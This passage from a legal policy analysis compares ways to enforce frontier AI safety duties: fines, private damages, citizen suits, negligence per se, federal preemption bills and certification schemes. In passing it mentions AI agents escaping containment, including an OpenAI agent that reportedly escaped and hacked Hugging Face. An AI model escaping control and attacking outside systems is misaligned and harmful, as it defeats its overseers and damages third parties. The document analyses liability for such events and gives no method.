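No study appears to have measured whether GDPR fines or GDPR damages do more to change what companies do. The nearest evidence comes from Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, who followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent the week after the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use had recovered, but use of advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely, was still down. There had been almost no large fines or damages awards by then, so companies may have been responding to what they expected regulators to do. The study cannot rule out other reasons why advertising was different.

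Victims of a data leak are unusually easy to identify, because the company has a list of them and must often notify them. Leaks are also common. DLA Piper counted an average of 363 reports a day in the year to January 2025. With so many disputes, the Court of Justice was able to issue about ten rulings on Article 82 in less than two years. Serious breaches of frontier safety duties should be much rarer, so courts might take decades to settle the same questions, and until then developers would not know what they might owe.

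If legislators copied Article 82 into the AI Act, most people would still have no claim over a missing risk assessment, because of the ruling in *Österreichische Post*. Copying the Bulgarian ruling would be more useful, because making the developer prove that its containment was adequate would help the victim of an escaped agent with the most technical part of the case.

### Citizen suits over pollution

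American environmental law offers a third model, in which a private party brings the case but the state receives the penalty. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a citizen can sue a company that is breaking the limits in its discharge permit. The citizen must first give the company and the authorities 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. The court can order the company to comply and to pay a civil penalty to the US Treasury, which in 2025 could reach $68,445 a day for each violation. A successful claimant can recover legal costs.

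This removes much of the problem with paying private enforcers, a problem that Illinois's biometric privacy law demonstrated on a large scale. The problem returns under California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on warnings about toxic chemicals, which lets claimants keep a quarter of the penalty. They send thousands of notices a year, and lawyers' fees make up most of the settlement money.

Citizen suits work well for water pollution because the polluter's own reports provide the evidence. Companies with permits must measure their discharges and file regular reports that anyone can read. If a company reports a higher concentration of mercury than its permit allows, the claimant can prove the violation without discovery or an expert.

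In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), Laidlaw's own figures showed that its waste incinerator in South Carolina had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times in eight years. The trial judge found no proof of harm to the river but imposed a penalty of $405,800. The Supreme Court held that the environmental groups had standing, because members who lived nearby had stopped fishing and swimming in the river out of reasonable concern, and because a penalty paid to the government could still deter further violations. But the deterrent was weak by the standard economic formula, since the judge estimated that Laidlaw had gained about $1.1 million by not complying, almost three times the penalty.

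A larger case shows how long the process can take. Environmental groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 under similar provisions of the Clean Air Act, over thousands of unlawful emissions from its complex in Baytown, Texas. A federal appeals court upheld a $14.25 million penalty in December 2024.

There is stronger evidence on how public fines affect compliance than on how citizen suits do. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by 217 American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. They found that an additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. The study covers one industry and relies on the mills' own reports, but it measures behavior, which the antitrust comparisons do not. There seems to be no equally convincing estimate for citizen suits. David Adelman and Jori Reilly-Diakun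 found in 2021 that these suits are concentrated in a few states with active environmental groups, so they do not reliably make up for public enforcement where it is weakest.

### A citizen suit for AI safety duties

Of all private claims, a citizen suit comes closest to covering a skipped safety test, because the claimant does not need to have lost money. But three features of pollution cases would be hard to reproduce in AI cases.

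Pollution usually affects a particular place, so Laidlaw's neighbors could show a personal stake in one river. An untested AI model exposes everyone to much the same risk, so a federal court, and some state courts, would probably hold that no one has standing to sue.

Pollution also tends to continue. The Supreme Court held in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) that citizens cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over violations wholly in the past. In *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a manufacturer had failed for years to file reports on its toxic chemicals, then filed them all after receiving a group's notice. The Court held that the group had no standing, since a penalty paid to the Treasury would not remedy an injury that was already over. An AI developer could do the same by publishing an overdue safety report during the 60-day notice period. An escaped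 AI agent may do all its damage in a few days, well before that period ends.

Finally, a discharge permit sets numeric limits. SB 53 lets developers word their own frameworks, and the public does not receive regular measurements to compare with the promises. A right to sue would have let the Midas Project take its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex to a judge, but the case would have depended on an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework. A legislature that wanted citizen suits to work for AI would first have to require specific tests and make enough of the results public for outsiders to tell whether a developer had complied.

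## How fines and lawsuits affect each other

A person who sues a company after a regulator has punished it can sometimes skip the hardest part of the case. But a law that strengthens either fines or private lawsuits can also block the other, and several bills in Congress would do that.

### Follow-on claims in competition law

In a follow-on claim, a private party seeks damages for an infringement that a regulator has already found. European competition law has detailed rules on these claims, most of them in the Damages Directive (Directive 2014/104).

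If the European Commission has found that companies formed a cartel, national courts may not contradict that finding. If a national authority made the finding, courts in the same country must treat the infringement as proved. Courts in other member states must accept the decision as at least prima facie evidence, which the company can rebut. The EU's Antitrust Damages Directive also presumes that cartels cause harm and pauses the time limit for suing while the authority investigates.

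A claimant who relies on a regulator's decision still has to prove the amount of the loss. After the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers in 2016, Royal Mail and BT used its decision to show that DAF had taken part. They still had to go through a long trial, with economists on both sides, before a British tribunal decided in 2023 that they had overpaid for their trucks by 5 percent.

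Claimants can also obtain some of the authority's evidence. The directive sorts the documents into three groups:

- A court can order disclosure of documents that existed before the investigation, such as emails between cartel members, at any time.
- Documents that someone prepared for the investigation, such as answers to the authority's questions, become available only once the authority has closed its case.
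- Leniency statements, in which a company confesses in return for a lower fine, stay closed permanently, as do settlement submissions.

The directive keeps leniency statements permanently secret, which settled a question the Court of Justice had left open. In *Pfleiderer* (2011), a customer of a German decorative-paper cartel wanted the leniency statements for its own claim. The Court told national judges to weigh each request, so a company considering a confession could not know who would read it. The directive also protects the first company to confess from most claims by people other than its own customers and suppliers.

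### Whether a fine under the AI Act would help claimants

The Damages Directive covers only competition law, and the AI Act itself gives victims no claim for damages. Someone injured by a model would have to sue under other law, such as national negligence law or the Product Liability Directive.

A Commission decision against a developer could still help people who sue it. In *Masterfoods* (2000), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that national courts may not contradict the Commission's decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, states the same rule. The AI Act does not, but the rule would probably still apply because the Court based it on national courts' general duty to cooperate with EU institutions. If so, a national court would have to accept a Commission decision that a developer never assessed its model's risks. The victim of a cyberattack would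 still have to prove that an assessment would have prevented the attack.

The Product Liability Directive also links enforcement by regulators to private lawsuits, because it requires judges to consider recalls and other safety interventions by the authorities. If the Commission asked a developer to withdraw a model, claimants could therefore use the request as evidence that the model was defective. Binding commitments from the developer would help claimants much less, because the Commission would accept them and close the matter without finding an infringement.

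### What claimants can take from the Commission's file

The AI Act's procedural rules do not give claimants a right to evidence like the one in the competition directive. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, only the accused developer gets access to the file, so injured people and even companies that filed a complaint cannot see it.

Article 8(10) also lets the developer use documents from the file only in the same case and in related proceedings about the AI Act. A consumer association's suit to enforce the Act might count as a related proceeding, but a family's negligence suit probably would not. The family could not, for instance, get a competitor's test results by demanding the copy that the developer's lawyers received.

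The restriction doesn't cover documents the developer already had, so a civil court can still order it to produce its own risk assessment if the claimant knows what to ask for. The Commission's decision might describe the relevant documents, but Article 9 makes this less likely by protecting business secrets and letting companies identify them in the decision itself. An "overriding interest" can justify disclosing a secret, but the regulation does not specify whether compensating victims qualifies.

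Anyone can also ask for EU documents under a 2001 regulation on public access. The energy company EnBW made such a request to prepare a claim against an electrical switchgear cartel. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that the Commission could presume, without checking each document, that disclosure would harm its investigations and the companies' commercial interests. The Commission would probably rely on the same presumption in AI cases.

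### Using a public enforcer's victory in an American court

American courts sometimes let a claimant rely on a judgment won by a public enforcer. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Securities and Exchange Commission had proved that a company misled its shareholders before a vote, and the Supreme Court allowed shareholders to use that finding in their own suit. California's courts take a similar approach, so if the state's attorney general proved at trial that a developer had skipped a test it had promised to run, the victims of a later accident would probably not have to prove it again.

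When a company settles with a regulator, it normally admits nothing, so the settlement does not help victims prove their own claims. A developer facing a $1 million penalty under SB 53 might therefore pay at once to avoid a finding that could help victims claim billions. That makes penalties easier for the attorney general to collect, but leaves victims without the finding they need.

### Breach of a safety statute as negligence

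A claimant can also rely on a safety statute when no enforcer has acted. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when his buggy collided with a car at night. He was driving without the lights that New York law required. The state's highest court held that driving without them was negligence in itself, so a jury could not excuse it as reasonable. Lawyers call this rule negligence per se. A court must still decide whether the negligence caused the harm.

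California's Evidence Code turns the rule into a presumption of negligence with four conditions:

1. The defendant broke a statute or regulation.
2. The breach caused death, injury or damage to property.
3. The harm was of the kind that the law aimed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group that the law aimed to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

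SB 53 neither mentions nor excludes this presumption. The legislature knew how to write an exclusion, because California's consumer privacy law forbids people to use its provisions as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. The presumption helps people who already have a negligence claim but does not create a right to sue.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so a developer that breaks a promise in it about containment also violates the statute. Victims of a resulting catastrophe would have a good argument for the presumption of negligence, but few other claimants would. The law aims to prevent catastrophes, and a court would probably hold that a chatbot user's suicide or a hacked company's repair bill is a different kind of harm. Also, a failure to publish a report will rarely cause an injury by itself.

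A breach of New York's RAISE Act is harder to use to establish negligence. The state treats breach of a specific statutory duty as negligence, but some judges have refused to do so when the statute gives no private right to sue, and the RAISE Act expressly gives none. Claimants can reply that the Act preserves existing rights and that negligence claims existed before it. No court appears to have decided the question for either law.

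### A safety framework as evidence of reasonable care

Even without the presumption, a claimant can show a jury the developer's framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court let the claimants use the police department's driving rules in a suit over a collision with a police car.

New York courts are more cautious. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman was hurt when another patron fell on her in the dark. The opera house's own rules required ushers to help people to their seats after the lights went down. The state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule does not prove negligence if the rule requires more than ordinary care.

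If every promise raised the legal standard, companies would promise less. This is a real risk under SB 53, which sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer's lawyers can remove from its framework any sentence they would not want a jury to read. A competitor's framework may therefore be better evidence of reasonable care than the defendant's own. If four leading developers promise to test dangerous agents offline, the fifth will struggle to argue that this precaution was unreasonable.

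### Compliance as a defense

A company can usually cite its compliance with safety rules as evidence of care, but not as a complete defense. Under federal car safety law, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt" a manufacturer from ordinary lawsuits. A proposal in the House Transportation Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* would reverse this by barring lawsuits against a manufacturer for failing to exceed the standard. Its stated purposes include uniform standards and less burden on interstate commerce.

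The argument for a regulatory compliance defense is that an expert agency has already balanced safety against cost, and juries should not repeat that judgment after each accident. This is reasonable where the agency has set a demanding test, such as how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. It makes little sense for SB 53, because a developer can comply by keeping modest promises of its own. The defense would let companies set the standard that makes them immune from lawsuits.

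Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can use compliance with a legal requirement as a defense only if that compliance caused the defect. The AI Act's duty to assess risks is unlikely to make a model dangerous, so developers will seldom be able to use this defense.

### Federal bills that would override state law

Congress can block state enforcement and private suits by overriding, or "preempting", state law. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens but preserve state laws of general application. The White House regards AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

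In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would suspend state laws on model development for three years but spare laws on how people use AI. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the suspension could cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained that the draft offered federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification in return. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. The institute wanted a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers.

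Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026; text from Rep. Trahan's office) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Its override of state law, unlike the June draft's, has no time limit. A state could argue that "new" excludes laws already in force, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the three state frontier laws as the targets.

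The federal penalty would be higher than the state ones, at up to $1 million per violation per day. If a breach saved a developer $50 million and had a one in five chance of leading to a penalty, the maximum federal penalty would be large enough to deter it after about 250 days, while SB 53's penalty for a single violation would never be large enough. State attorneys general could opt in and sue under the federal law. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A small federal settlement might therefore end the state's case too.

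The bill preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers. Ordinary negligence law seems to fit that description, but the clause does not mention tort claims. A developer could argue that a claim for failing to warn about a catastrophic risk amounts to a state disclosure duty, which the bill forbids. A paper published by the Senate Commerce Committee argued against an earlier ban on state AI regulation because the Supreme Court treats common-law lawsuits as a form of regulation.

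Courts can also block a lawsuit that a statute appears to preserve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her claim 5–4, even though the car safety law preserves such suits. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices, and a win for the driver would have removed that choice. If federal rules let AI developers choose among safeguards, a developer could make the same argument.

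The FRONTIER Act would bar most suits against licensed verifiers, the private organizations that assess the largest developers. If a model caused a catastrophe after a verifier had assessed it, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing proof of willful misconduct, not just carelessness. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill's override leaves "a serious hole in regulatory oversight" while the market for verifiers develops, and that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

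None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Senate talks on a duty of care had also stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

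Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that AI legislation must also survive a possible veto by President Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

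Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed federal standards, continuous testing and incident reports. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who left open how these would be enforced but mentioned civil or criminal penalties. A draft from Sen. Blackburn's office goes further toward private enforcement, with a table of contents that lists developer liability, a federal right to sue and preemption.

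### Ball's certification proposal

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes exchanging some private liability for closer supervision. The government would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and a developer could volunteer for certification by one of them. In return, nobody could bring a tort claim against the developer over a customer's misuse of its models.

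The private bodies would audit developers every year and could withdraw a developer's protection. The government could revoke a private body's license, which would end the protection of every developer that body had certified. A developer would also lose protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball would keep ordinary liability for a developer's own use of its models, so the proposal would not have protected OpenAI when its agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

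Ball argues that government agencies are too slow to write good standards for a fast-moving technology, and that competing private bodies could experiment. He limits the immunity to tort claims because he is mainly concerned with physical harm and property loss. He also compares developers with telephone companies, which do not pay when a customer uses the phone for fraud. The comparison is weaker for a model that explains how to carry out a crime, because a telephone company does not make the fraudster more skilled.

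One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2008. Ball answers that a lenient certifier could lose its license, which would also seriously threaten its customers. But the government would have to detect the leniency, which requires much of the expertise Ball doubts governments can maintain.

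Victims would also bear more of the cost of misuse. A hospital could not recover damages from a certified developer that had been merely careless, and the attacker probably could not pay. Ball considers an exception for very large incidents, such as those causing more than $500 million in property damage. That would give victims of catastrophes a legal claim, but a company might be unable to pay them in full.

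If courts usually reject misuse claims today, the immunity would take little away from victims, but it would also give developers little reason to volunteer. Developers would find it attractive only if courts started holding them liable, which is also when victims would lose the most.

The FRONTIER Act also uses licensed private verifiers, but it requires the largest developers to use them, and its immunity clause protects the verifiers instead of the developers.

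### Whether lawsuits make companies write less down

An engineer's written warning may prevent an accident, but it may also help a claimant prove that the company knew of the danger. Companies therefore have a reason to keep fewer records, although the evidence on how much they do so comes from other fields.

The closest comparison is with data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, is based on interviews with more than 60 people who work on breaches. It found that lawyers often took control of investigations and discouraged technical experts from writing down their findings, because a court might order the company to hand them over. Interviews cannot show how common this practice is, but AI developers could easily copy it.

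Evidence from competition law is less clear. Leniency applications fell by more than half between 2015 and 2020 in the countries that the OECD tracks, and many lawyers blame the growth of damages claims. But the fall extended well beyond Europe, so the EU's Damages Directive cannot be the only cause.

Evidence from medicine gives some reason to doubt that the threat of lawsuits determines whether people disclose mistakes. Doctors in the United States face many more malpractice suits than those in Canada, yet a 2006 survey of more than 2,600 doctors found similar attitudes in both countries toward telling patients about errors. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit mistakes and offer compensation, new claims fell by about a third. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but it did not lead to a surge in lawsuits.

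Nobody appears to have measured how much the fear of lawsuits discourages AI developers from documenting risks. The frontier laws limit this effect by requiring developers to write a framework and report serious incidents. But developers can still write a vague framework and interpret the reporting threshold narrowly. Fear of fines gives them the same incentive, so abolishing private suits would not solve the problem.

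Legislators can stop a report from being used as evidence without shielding the company from liability. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, but claimants can still prove the same facts with other evidence. A 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks likewise keeps companies' reports out of court. SB 53 has no comparable rule for incident reports made under it.

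### Private suits when the regulator does not act

Some laws let a private party sue only after the authorities have had a chance to act. Examples are citizen suits over pollution and California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004, which covers breaches of employment law. Under the California act, a worker must first notify a state agency. If the agency does not take up the case within 65 days, the worker can sue for the civil penalties that the state could have claimed. Under a 2024 reform, the state gets 65 percent of the money and the workers get 35 percent.

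If SB 53 had a similar rule, the attorney general could stop a weak case by investigating it first. That partly answers the objection that private enforcers lack a prosecutor's judgment. But an understaffed office would not have time to judge a technical complaint before a short deadline. In employment cases, the state has investigated only a small share of the notices it receives, and the courts do most of the screening.

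### Rewards for informants

The federal False Claims Act rewards people who reveal fraud against the government. An informant files a lawsuit in secret on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. The informant receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the department takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. In the 2024 fiscal year, informants filed 979 such suits, and these cases brought in more than $2.4 billion.

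Letting informants sue on the government's behalf would make it easier to get evidence of AI safety violations and to bring a case without a personal injury. An engineer who knows that a developer skipped a biological weapons test has evidence that no outsider could get. The engineer would not need to have been injured, because the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) that an informant can rely on the government's injury. The False Claims Act already allows such suits if a developer lies about safety tests to win a government contract. For other breaches, Congress would have to create a new claim. That claim would also face a constitutional dispute, since a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that informants who sue for the government unlawfully exercise executive power.

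A simpler option is to pay people for information and leave the lawsuit to the authorities. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The EU's AI Act offers no rewards, although 10 percent of a $900 million European fine would be $90 million.

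### A private right for injured people only

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, lets people sue over a violation only if it injured them. Under the state's consumer privacy law, consumers can sue over data breaches caused by poor security, while public authorities enforce the other duties. Statutory damages for these breaches were originally set at $100 to $750 per person per incident.

A frontier AI law could let the attorney general act against developers that skip required tests or reports, and let anyone harmed in an incident sue if the developer had broken its own safety framework. Claimants would then avoid disputes over whether the developer owed them a duty and took reasonable care. The law could also let them recover purely financial losses.

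Private plaintiffs would still have to show that the breach caused the harm. This would remain very hard for a company whose attacker had secretly used a model, unless the statute made the developer prove that proper safeguards would have made no difference.
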